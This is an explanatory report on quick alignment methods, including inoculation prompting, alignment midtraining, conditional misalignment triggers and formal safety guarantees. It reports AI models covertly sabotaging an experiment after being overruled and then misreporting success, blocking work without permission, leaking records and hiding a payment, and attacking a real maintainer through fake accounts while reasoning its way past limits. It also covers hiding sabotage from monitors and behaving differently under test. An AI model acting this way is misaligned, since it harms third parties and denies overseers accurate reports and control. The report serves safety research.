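If the damage comes from what bad answers imply about the assistant, a developer can change what they imply without changing the answers. Inoculation prompting does this by asking for the bad behaviour in the training prompt. Two separate papers, both called *Inoculation Prompting*, introduced the technique in October 2025 (Tan and colleagues, 2025; Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025).

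Suppose a dataset contains programming answers that cheat by hard-coding the result of the one visible test. The developer adds a request for this to every training prompt and removes it when the model goes into use. This pair uses an invented task and part of an instruction from Wichers and colleagues:

| When | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Training | Write a function that returns the larger of two numbers. Your code should only work on the provided test case. Test: larger(3, 5) = 5 |
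| Use | Write a function that returns the larger of two numbers. Test: larger(3, 5) = 5 |

The developer leaves the training answer, a function that always returns 5, unchanged and fine-tunes on the altered prompts in the usual way. When the model is in use, the prompt can also ask for the opposite, a general solution.

This probably works because the loss for supervised fine-tuning, −log p(y | x), is smaller when the prompt makes the answer more likely. Suppose the model gives the cheating answer a probability of 0.01 under the plain prompt, for a loss of 4.6, and 0.6 under the inoculation prompt, for a loss of 0.5. If the model has only two options, cheating or not, the gradient on its preference for cheating is proportional to 1 − p, which falls from 0.99 to 0.40. Tan and colleagues argue that less surprising data puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general. What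 the model still learns can be tied to prompts that request cheating.

Their experiments support this explanation fairly well. A prompt that described the unwanted behaviour reduced emergent misalignment, while a similarly worded placebo without the description did not. They also taught a Qwen model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish, and the prompt "You are Bob" then inoculated it against learning to answer in Spanish. A similar link between Alice and capital letters had a weaker effect, so the explanation is probably incomplete.

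In the simplest demonstration, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model normally learned both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", it learned to answer unrelated questions in English, though still often in capitals. Tan and colleagues then used "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in the training prompts for three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, and the misalignment fell substantially on all three. The models kept the narrow habit, so the one trained on insecure code still wrote insecure code. To prevent that as well, a developer needs a training prompt that tells the model to write insecure code.

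Wichers and colleagues tested whether models could learn something useful from flawed data. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights entirely on cheating answers. With two of the four inoculation prompts, it solved more coding problems correctly than it had before training, probably because the cheating answers still taught it to follow instructions and write valid code. They also trained a Llama model on restaurant reviews in which every mention of ambience came with a high rating. The best inoculation prompt recovered most of the accuracy the model had lost by relying on that pattern.

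To choose a prompt, Wichers and colleagues recommend trying candidates on the model before training and keeping the one that brings out the most bad behaviour. In four cases, the amount of bad behaviour a prompt brought out correlated with how well it worked as an inoculation, with coefficients between 0.57 and 0.90. In a fifth, no candidate affected the base model, so this measure was useless. Small differences in wording can matter too. In a test of sycophancy, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

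The developer also has to know in advance which behaviour to ask for. The effect may weaken over longer training runs, and two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested became more willing to misbehave on request. Prompts that resemble the inoculation prompt can also bring the behaviour back. However, adding the prompt to clean data did not significantly reduce task performance, so a developer who suspects a problem but can't find the bad examples loses little by using it.

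Both papers studied only supervised fine-tuning, whereas reward hacking usually arises in reinforcement learning. Golechha and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on Olmo 7B six times, with a different instruction about cheating each time. The model learned to cheat in every run, and the highest rates of misbehaviour in the tests on monitoring and framing came from runs with inoculation prompts. This is weak evidence against the method because each instruction was used in only one run, but Anthropic's clearer results may not hold for other models.

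### Inoculating with a new word

An ordinary inoculation prompt uses words that also appear in many other contexts. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) replaces the prompt with a quarantine token, a new word added to the model's vocabulary. The token has no earlier associations, and a developer can block the model from ever producing it. But the model has to learn the token's meaning in midtraining before the token can inoculate against anything.

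The base model came from Nvidia's Nemotron family and had 120 billion weights. Its midtraining text included 300 million tokens of documents about AIs that misbehave in quarantine mode and behave well outside it, plus an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text to limit forgetting. In one document, a user reports jaw pain and a heavy left arm, and the AI, in quarantine mode, suggests rest and ibuprofen. A researcher notes that outside this mode, the AI would immediately send the user to emergency services.

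After general chat training, they fine-tuned the model on about 18,000 conversations containing dangerous advice about money, health and extreme sports, with a system prompt that placed it in quarantine mode. When they tested it without the token, it gave dangerous advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same system prompts but no special midtraining. On six broader tests, its misalignment rate was 17%, compared with 41% for the other model. Harmless features of the training answers, such as being in German, still carried over to other conversations.

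Plain inoculation prompting did better than the new method on dangerous advice and about as well on the broader tests, without any midtraining. The new method was also hard to tune. Using 1.8 billion tokens of documents instead of 300 million made the results worse, and settings that worked on a model with 120 billion weights failed on one with 30 billion and gave mixed results on one with 550 billion.

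Documents about harmless topics, such as an AI that talks constantly about baking when in quarantine mode, also reduced misalignment on the broader tests. The average drop was 13 points, compared with 20 for documents about unsafe AIs.

The method looked better in reinforcement learning. When O'Brien and colleagues rewarded models for giving dangerous advice, the version with the widest mix of unsafe topics stayed well behaved outside quarantine mode in every run, while inoculation prompting failed in at least one run. But when the reward also covered following formatting instructions, inoculation prompting did better. For a developer with little time, the ordinary prompt is the better one to try first.

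### Adding documents about well-behaved AI

Pretraining text contains a lot of fiction and commentary about AIs that turn against people. A model may learn from this text that AIs behave this way and then do so itself, which researchers call self-fulfilling misalignment. *Alignment Pretraining* tested this by training four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and about 550 billion tokens of training text.

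One model received ordinary text, and another received text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two received ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents ranged from research papers to film plots and showed AIs making either good or bad choices in high-stakes situations. The researchers then gave each model thousands of questions with two options, one of them misaligned.

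| Training text | Bad choices, situations in the documents | Bad choices, new situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| With documents about bad AIs | 51% | 40% |
| With documents about good AIs | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing would give 50%, so the model trained on ordinary text had only a slight preference for the good option. Training on documents about good AIs produced a strong preference, which extended to situations the documents had not covered. Adding these documents also worked much better than filtering, and it is easier than finding all the text that should be removed.

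The difference persisted after post-training. After supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and with a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on text about good AIs made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Surprisingly, the model trained on text about bad AIs also did better than the ordinary one. Part of the benefit may come from making the subject familiar, which gives post-training something to build on.

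Average scores on seven capability tests fell from 49% to 45%. Each version was trained only once, so chance could explain some of this difference. The documents did not protect models against emergent misalignment from later fine-tuning. Multiple-choice questions also differ greatly from tasks in which agents use real tools, and on those tasks OpenAI's similar documents had little effect on average.

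For a developer with little time, the most useful result is that the documents still work when added late in training. When they were added in a final phase of 1 billion tokens, half of them synthetic, the post-trained model made bad choices 15.2% of the time, close to the 13.2% for a model trained on the documents throughout. Adding them late also lowered capability scores by about two points, instead of the four lost when they were used throughout.

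### Constitutional midtraining and a stress test

The documents can describe the principles a particular model should follow, rather than AIs in general, as Anthropic's documents about Claude's constitution did. *Constitutional Midtraining* (Cho, Tice and colleagues, 2026) studied this approach and concluded that the gains come from having the content in the training text. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes that study as one in which post-training brings out the intended character and midtraining is expected to extend it to behaviour that fine-tuning doesn't cover.

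Their experiments show how conflicting examples can weaken the effect of such documents. They trained models with up to 110 billion weights to choose ships for trade routes. They first trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a fair-minded charter, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the first group followed the charter 90% of the time, and the second chose profit 92% of the time.

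The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. Despite 190 million tokens of midtraining, charter-following fell from 90% to 13% in the first group, and profit-seeking fell from 92% to 46% in the second. Those 164 examples were the only ones that showed what to do when the motives conflict, so it was reasonable for the models to learn from them. In practice, a large post-training dataset may easily contain a few such examples by mistake. Ordinary conversation wouldn't reveal the change, because the altered models still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

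Baines and colleagues also tested whether documents can teach rules that fine-tuning never demonstrates. For two such rules, midtraining raised compliance from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The gains shrank when the documents described the rules without showing anyone follow them. This is a serious limit, because developers want documents to cover the situations they can't demonstrate.

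The kind of post-training also mattered. In another model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning.

### What fits into three months

The times below are rough estimates based on Olmo 3's 47 days of pretraining and nine of post-training, and they leave out testing.

| Method | Stage | Compute | Calendar time | What the developer reruns |
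|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation prompting | Post-training | One more sentence per training prompt | Hours to 9 days | The affected stage and any later ones |
| Inoculation midtraining | Midtraining | About 600 million tokens | 2 to 4 weeks | Midtraining and post-training |
| Constitutional midtraining | Midtraining | Up to 1 billion tokens of documents in the stress test | 2 to 4 weeks | Midtraining and post-training |
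| Alignment pretraining, added late | After midtraining | About 1 billion tokens | 2 to 3 weeks | Post-training |
| Alignment pretraining, from the start | Pretraining | About 20,000 chip-hours for 6.9 billion weights | 8 weeks or more | Everything |

The last two rows differ greatly in compute. If compute grows in proportion to the number of tokens, adding the documents late to the model with 6.9 billion weights takes roughly 36 chip-hours, plus post-training. A full run takes 20,000 chip-hours even for this small model, or about 13 days on 64 chips. But if a developer is already about to start pretraining, including the documents adds only about 1% to the text.

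A developer whose training times match Olmo 3's could complete only one full pretraining run in three months. It would have to start within about three weeks to leave two weeks for testing. A company whose pretraining takes several months could use this option only for its next model.

Adding documents late in training allows more experimentation. If each round of writing documents, training on them, repeating post-training and testing the result takes three weeks, the developer has time for four rounds and could start the last one about nine weeks in.

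A developer can still use inoculation prompting until about two weeks before the deadline, even if it has to repeat all of post-training. If the developer has already caught its model cheating in reinforcement learning, this is the method to try first. It would need several runs because results vary so much between them. Fixing the faulty tests at the same time would remove the reward for cheating.

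## How quick methods fail after they appear to work

After fine-tuning a model or inoculating its training prompts, a developer will rerun its tests and usually find less of the bad behaviour. That result can mislead in at least four ways. For example, the developer whose model reported unfinished tasks as complete might find that the false reports have disappeared from its tests after a week of fine-tuning.

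| Failure | In the example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The fix covers only the tested cases | The model reports honestly on programming tasks, which the developer tested, but still makes false reports about spreadsheets | Tests on other kinds of work |
| The behaviour survives behind a trigger | The model makes false reports only when a prompt asks for a status line in the format of the bad training examples | Tests that imitate the bad training examples |
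| Several safeguards fail for the same reason | The model invents a plausible excuse for skipping a step, which convinces both the monitor that reads its reasoning and the customer who reads its report | Tests of all the safeguards on the same cases |
| The model behaves differently in tests | The model reports honestly whenever it detects a test, and makes false reports to customers | Checks on real use, or experiments that change whether the model detects a test |

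Spreadsheets are an ordinary kind of work that the fix didn't cover, so broader testing would find the problem. A trigger is a cue that training has tied to the bad behaviour. It can be as irrelevant as a line of formatting, so a developer who doesn't know about it could test every kind of work and still miss it. More tests don't help if the model can distinguish all of them from real use.

### New scenarios for agents

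Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to its blackmail test, and the fix covered little beyond the tested cases. Lynch and colleagues looked for failures beyond that test by placing models from six companies as agents in new invented workplaces, where an AI auditor simulated the coworkers and computer systems. They published four case studies.

In one test, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as the research agent on a fictional project at an AI company to remove a model's internal representations of introspection. After the project lead overruled its objection, Gemini secretly changed the experiment so that it would remove nothing, reported a successful run, and admitted the change only when the lead asked pointed questions. It interfered in 19 of 20 runs and concealed the interference in 11. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, interfered covertly once. The other ten models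 never did in 20 runs each, though that result is still consistent with a rate as high as about 14% for each model.

Five of those ten were Claude models. They hid nothing, but all of them sometimes blocked or altered the experiment openly and without permission. The rate ranged from 2 of 20 runs for Opus 4.7 to 13 of 20 for Opus 4.6. Honesty seems to have held up better in this scenario than deference to the people in charge. Most other companies' models showed the same pattern, so Anthropic's training may not be the reason.

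Another case study put GPT-5.5 on the laptop of a founder who was closing his company. In one run, the model sent investors a payout figure that the company's lawyer had not approved, even though the files contained the lawyer's instruction to wait. It omitted a suspicious $35,000 payment to the founder from a reply to an investor, and later removed the payment from a record. It refused only when the founder asked it to rewrite the board minutes. In a second run, it declined to send the figure. In a third, it passed the founder's private records to the lawyer and warned investors after the founder had told it to stop. Training a model only against helping with fraud might make such leaks more common, and a test for fraud would show the improvement without detecting them.

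In the remaining two case studies, models mislabelled transcripts to influence later outcomes and coached people to disclose confidential information. Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for failures, and they adjusted the sabotage scenario mainly against Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rates therefore don't measure how common this conduct is in real use or how companies' models compare on safety.

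### Conditional misalignment

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three common remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing harmless examples into the bad data, fine-tuning on harmless data afterwards, and changing the training prompts so that the bad behaviour looks acceptable, as inoculation prompting does. Each remedy removed most or all of the misalignment in the usual tests, but broad misalignment returned when the researchers changed the test prompts to resemble the training data. They worked mainly with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and repeated parts of the study on DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B.

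The simplest experiment fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% were misaligned when the user asked about making quick money in the maritime industry.

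| Training | Model | Trigger | Misaligned without trigger | Misaligned with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | A code template | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | A code template | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | A code template | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code that users requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | A mention of class materials | Near 0% | 7.1% |
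| Insecure code that users requested for teaching | GPT-4o | A mention of class materials | Not clearly different | 0.3% |

The code template was a system prompt that told the model to write its answer as a piece of text in Python, though the questions had nothing to do with programming.

The hidden effect ranged from large to barely measurable. Fine-tuning on 10,000 harmless chats afterwards removed nearly all of it, which should help developers who finish with a long stage of ordinary safety training. Mixing harmless data with the insecure code was much less effective. The total amount of bad data also predicted misalignment on individual questions poorly. On some questions, misalignment peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and then fell as the share rose.

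Betley and colleagues found that training on requested insecure code causes no broad misalignment. The result on teaching revises this finding, which still holds for ordinary questions, because a classroom framing was enough to bring back some of the misalignment in GPT-4.1.

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that training can lower its loss either by shifting the model's behaviour everywhere or by tying the new behaviour to features of the training prompts. Harmless data mostly counteracts the general shift, because it penalises bad answers to ordinary prompts, but it leaves much of the tied behaviour in place. Even when prompts contained those features, though, the remedies usually lowered the rate of misalignment.

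How much the remaining misalignment matters depends on how often the trigger appears. Suppose a company releases the GPT-4o model from the first row of the table, and one conversation in 100 contains something like the code template. A million conversations would include 10,000 with the trigger and about 2,200 misaligned answers. A test without the template would find almost none of them. The researchers knew which trigger to test because they had written the bad data themselves, but a developer whose data accidentally contains a few bad examples would have to guess.

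### The dispute over inoculation results

Inoculation prompting is especially prone to this problem because the developer deliberately adds the possible trigger to the training prompts. In early 2026, Riché and a co-author who writes as nielsrolf argued that the method causes "conditionalization", meaning that the model learns to behave differently depending on whether the inoculation prompt is present.

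This would confound the usual experiment, which compares an inoculated model with a plain one. The plain model gets test prompts much like its training prompts, while the inoculated model gets prompts that lack a sentence it saw in every training example. If the inoculated model behaves better, it may have learned less of the bad habit, or it may have learned all of it and linked it to the missing sentence.

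Tan and colleagues tried a placebo prompt, which did not help, so a mere change of prompt can't explain the whole benefit. But this result doesn't rule out a link to the meaning of the inoculation prompt, and other evidence suggests there is one. Bejjani (2026) trained a Llama model with 1 billion weights on risky financial advice and found an almost perfect correlation between how well a prompt inoculated and how strongly it acted as a trigger when he put it back.

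Dubiński and colleagues found that quite different prompts can act as triggers too. They trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, along with 3,000 harmless examples. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same answer format as the 90 examples. Adding "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training prompts nearly eliminated this in most runs, but adding the same sentence to the test prompt raised the rate to close to 100%. "When roleplaying, be funny!" also brought the persona back, in up to 90% of answers from some trained models and none from others. So did the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". With a differently worded inoculation prompt, only very similar prompts acted as triggers, so these results don't show what usually happens.

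After GPT-4.1 was inoculated against the insecure code data with "You are a malicious, evil assistant", harmless system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought out misaligned answers, which they did not do in the original model. This is more worrying in practice, because a customer could easily write such a prompt.

The best reply to the critique comes from Anthropic's production experiments, in which MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation cut emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%. Dubiński and colleagues tried to explain why the method worked so much better there. Anthropic used reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on its own answers. When Dubiński and colleagues imitated this with fine-tuning, misalignment under the exact inoculation prompt fell from 21.6% to 11.6% in GPT-4.1. This also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. Anthropic's models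 also wrote out their reasoning, and including reasoning in the training data reduced misalignment further. Under the exact prompt, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 3.1% of the time, compared with 18.4% in an earlier version of the experiment without reasoning.

The reply is incomplete because Anthropic tested its models without the inoculation prompt, so it did not look for the trigger. But Dubiński and colleagues did not run reinforcement learning. For now, a developer that uses inoculation prompting should also test the model with the inoculation prompt, its opposite and some loosely similar sentences. These tests take a few hours.

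Conditional misalignment can also arise in a realistic pipeline without inoculation. MacDiarmid and colleagues took models that had learned to cheat and gave them ordinary safety training on chats. Misalignment disappeared from chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests with agents.

### The attack on a real software maintainer

A gap between how models behave in chats and in long tasks appeared again in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise that asked it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In the worst run, the model targeted a real software maintainer unconnected to the exercise. It submitted malicious code to the maintainer's project and created fake accounts to press for the code's approval. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), no real-world harm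 resulted.

The conditions were unusually permissive because the institute had deliberately turned on internet access and turned off the model's cyber safeguards. The Record quotes the institute's admission that its design choices "to some degree" enabled the behaviour. Still, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

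The model had called the maintainer a "persona", as if the maintainer were part of the exercise. If that mistake caused the attack, correcting it should prevent the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this in a simulation without internet access. They returned the model to the point just before it submitted the code, gave it a summary of its earlier work, and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person on the real internet.

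The model could have worked out from the added facts that it should not attack, but adding them did not stop it. With about four of them, it answered more often than not, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Yet with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, counting preparation as well as attempts. An explicit instruction not to attack worked far better, although the model still went ahead in 3 of 25 runs.

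Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the model's arguments that the maintainer was simulated. In about 90% of its answers, the model cited a file that human developers commonly add to their projects for AI coding assistants. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of simulation, though Anthropic had released the model in June of that year. Every invalid argument they found favoured the conclusion that would let the model carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training which rewards finished tasks encourages it, but they didn't have enough information about Anthropic's training to check.

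Five other models also often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. With either question, a developer that tested judgement by asking would have overestimated how safely these models act during a long task.

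Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". It had reached a similar view of the model's reasoning when it investigated separate incidents, and its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) names motivated reasoning and the harmful pursuit of narrow tasks as problems to correct. The incidents also led Anthropic to raise its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its September system card for the next version of the model.

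### Safeguards that fail together

Developers usually accept that any one safeguard can fail and therefore use several. This approach, called defence in depth, is standard in fields such as nuclear power. Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that its value depends on whether the safeguards fail under the same conditions. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail at once in one in 10 billion cases if their failures were independent, but in 10% of cases if they always failed together.

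Researchers compared seven alignment techniques against seven general conditions that could defeat them. The techniques include training on human feedback, training on AI feedback and changing a model's activations. The conditions include a sudden jump in capabilities and developers' unwillingness to accept the alignment tax. The researchers tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these weaknesses but also differ noticeably. Their analysis is theoretical, so it identifies plausible overlaps but doesn't measure how often the techniques fail together.

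Most real cases probably lie between complete independence and complete overlap. Suppose three safeguards each fail in 10% of cases. In 5% of cases a shared cause defeats all three, and otherwise they fail independently. Each then has a failure rate r in the remaining cases, where

0.05 + 0.95r = 0.10

so r is about 0.053. The chance that all three fail is

0.05 + 0.95r³ ≈ 0.0501

or about 5%, compared with 0.1% if they were fully independent. A fourth safeguard of the same kind would hardly lower it. A cruder one that fails 30% of the time, but for unrelated reasons, would lower it to about 1.5%. Dung and Mai make the same recommendation in general terms, that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if its failures have different causes.

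Motivated reasoning is a plausible shared cause of quick methods' failures. In an April 2026 test by UK AISI, in 65% of the cases where Claude Mythos Preview continued to sabotage safety research, its reasoning described the sabotage while its reports presented the work as harmless. A monitor that reads the reasoning could catch this even if a person reading the reports could not. But if the model has first persuaded itself that its target is fake, its reasoning looks innocent too. Järviniemi and colleagues say that, for this reason, Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the company's own incidents.

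A single human error can also defeat several safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The developers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error connected them to the internet. This error removed the barrier around the models and made their instructions false. The usual cyber safeguards were off for testing.

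Combining quick methods is most useful when they depend on different conditions. A system prompt, fine-tuning and a reasoning monitor all rely to some extent on the model interpreting its situation correctly. A sandbox, which limits the systems a program can reach, works even if the model misinterprets its situation, provided engineers configure it properly.

### Test awareness and newer models

Defenders of quick methods can reply that researchers found these failures by testing and that newer models have improved, but testing has also missed failures. Anthropic had noticed reckless behaviour in Mythos 5 before release, and after the incidents it searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four cases and nothing else as severe. An earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) also records that the institute's security team discovered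 the July attacks from unusual data transfers, during an exercise to measure hacking ability. The safety tests before release had not predicted how far the model would go.

The best evidence for the claim about newer models comes from Järviniemi and colleagues, who ran a set of 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises several times on most models. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

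| Developer | Older to newer models |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8: 8%; Mythos 5: 60%; Opus 5: 1%; Mythos 5.1: 0.3%; Opus 5.5: 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5: 0%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 7%; GPT-6 Astra: 32% |

Anthropic's models improved greatly after Mythos 5, while OpenAI's got worse. Some of the rates were also low partly because the models lacked opportunity. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because of practical obstacles, whereas the newer Claude models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope.

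Test awareness makes both trends harder to interpret because it can distort results in either direction. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may misbehave more, because it expects no real harm. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% may overstate how often it would misbehave on the real internet. Models may also behave better when they suspect that their alignment is being tested. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in such a test in only 2% of runs, but the newer Claude models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the newer models had become better aligned or better at recognising the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about which explanation is right.

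A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave better. In the sabotage scenario from summer 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in an evaluation in 12 of 20 runs, more than any other model. It secretly sabotaged 7 of those 12 runs and 4 of the other 8, so suspicion made little visible difference in this small sample.

Models' awareness of being tested is a growing problem, at least at Anthropic. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the company's figures for Mythos 5.2, which come from tools that read a model's internal activations. In 43% of audit transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and this appeared to shape a real choice, compared with 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists undetected test awareness and hidden context-dependent misalignment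 among the limits of its assessment.

The evidence supports a modest version of the defenders' reply. Testing finds serious failures, and Anthropic's newer models do better on tests for the failures it has found. We don't yet know whether they would also do better when nothing suggests they are being tested. Researchers could find out more by suppressing a model's internal representation of being tested and measuring how its behaviour changes, but cheema found little or no estimate of that effect in the Mythos 5.2 system card.

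## What a formal safety guarantee consists of

Unlike more testing, a proof could settle how a model behaves when nothing suggests it is being tested, because a proof would also cover untested cases. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out what such a proof would need for an AI system that acts in the world. Its co-authors include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

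The framework has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The specification is a precise statement of which behaviour or outcomes are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure that checks the system against the specification, within the world model, and produces a certificate, which is evidence that other people can check. The finished claim has this form:

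Under this world model, P(the system violates the specification) ≤ δ

If δ is zero, the system can never violate the specification as long as the world model is right.

In the formal definition, the world model takes the current state and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what could happen next. Using a set lets the engineers leave some probabilities unspecified, whereas a single distribution would require an exact value for each. The bound then has to hold for every distribution in the set.

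### A tank that must not overfill

Suppose a water company wants software to keep the water in a tank below 180 cm. Every minute, the software reads a level sensor and opens or closes the inlet valve. The engineers write a world model with four assumptions:

- The sensor is wrong by at most 3 cm.
- With the valve open, the water rises by at most 2 cm a minute.
- With the valve closed, the water doesn't rise.
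- The valve sticks open on at most one closing in 10 million.

The model doesn't specify how much water customers use, so the level may fall by any amount. The specification requires the water to stay below 180 cm for the next 24 hours. The software keeps the valve closed in any minute when the sensor reads 170 cm or more, and opens it at most ten times a day.

To verify this, we assume at first that the valve never sticks, and that the water is below 175 cm at the start of some minute. If the sensor reads less than 170 cm, the true level is below 173 cm. It can rise by at most 2 cm in a minute, so it stays below 175 cm. If the sensor reads 170 cm or more, the valve is closed and the water doesn't rise. Either way, the water is below 175 cm when the next minute starts, and the same argument applies. A tank that starts the day below 175 cm therefore stays below 175 cm.

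That leaves the valve. If it starts the day closed, it closes at most ten times, so the chance that it sticks at least once is no more than 10 × 1/10,000,000. The guarantee is

P(water reaches 180 cm within 24 hours) ≤ 1/1,000,000

The true risk under this model is probably lower, since customers may draw off enough water to prevent an overflow even when the valve sticks. Counting every stuck valve as a failure keeps the proof simple and errs toward overstating the risk.

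The proof also doesn't depend on how the software decides when to open the valve. A neural network could make that decision, perhaps to use cheap electricity, as long as a small program called a gatekeeper blocked every command that broke the two rules. Dalrymple and colleagues want powerful AI systems to work this way, with the verifier approving each output before it can affect the world.

### Levels of strength

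The framework ranks possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against models people have made | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard tests |
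| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | Logic, with neural networks to recognise human concepts | An automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None, because the specification covers all possible worlds | Written by AI in parts that people have audited | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
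| 6 | | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the chance of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

If outside experts audited the tank's world model, it would be at level 3. The specification is also at level 3. The verifier is at level 10 because the proof fits into a few sentences, and strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. By this ranking, the honeypot evaluations that developers use to check quick methods are at level 1 or 2, and an AI judge that applies a written constitution is a level 2 specification.

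### "Do not deceive the user"

All three parts become much harder if the company also runs a chatbot for its customers and wants a guarantee that the chatbot won't deceive them.

The specification needs a definition of lying, and philosophers have not agreed on one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, some hold that a lie requires an intention to deceive and others don't. One test case is a student who cheated but tells the dean he didn't. He knows the dean won't believe him, but he denies it because the dean punishes only students who confess. The jurist Hugo Grotius held that comforting a sick friend with a falsehood isn't lying, because the friend can be presumed to consent. A chatbot that did the same for a frightened customer would satisfy a specification that included Grotius's exception and violate one that didn't.

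Mathematical definitions differ as well. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways to measure deception in conversations such as a house sale. Suppose a house has no garage, but the buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that it has one and a 95% chance that any given statement by the seller is true.

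| What the seller says about a garage | Buyer's new belief in a garage | Change in belief | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is none | 5% | 45 points | 5 points |
| There is one | 95% | 45 points | 95 points |
| Nothing | 50% | 0 points | 50 points |

An earlier measure, deceptive regret, is based on the change in belief, so the honest answer and the lie get the same score. Abdulhai and colleagues proposed using the distance from the truth instead, which agreed with human judgements better than the other measures they tested. A developer would still have to decide whether keeping quiet about the garage counts as deception.

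The world model would have to include the facts on every subject that customers ask about, and how each customer's beliefs respond to an answer. The buyer in the example trusts every statement equally, unlike real people. To avoid modelling the customer, the developer could require only that the chatbot never states what it believes to be false. But Dalrymple and colleagues point out that verifying this needs a reliable way to extract a model's beliefs, which is difficult for a black box. Asking the model isn't enough, since *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) notes that self-reports do not directly establish an internal belief.

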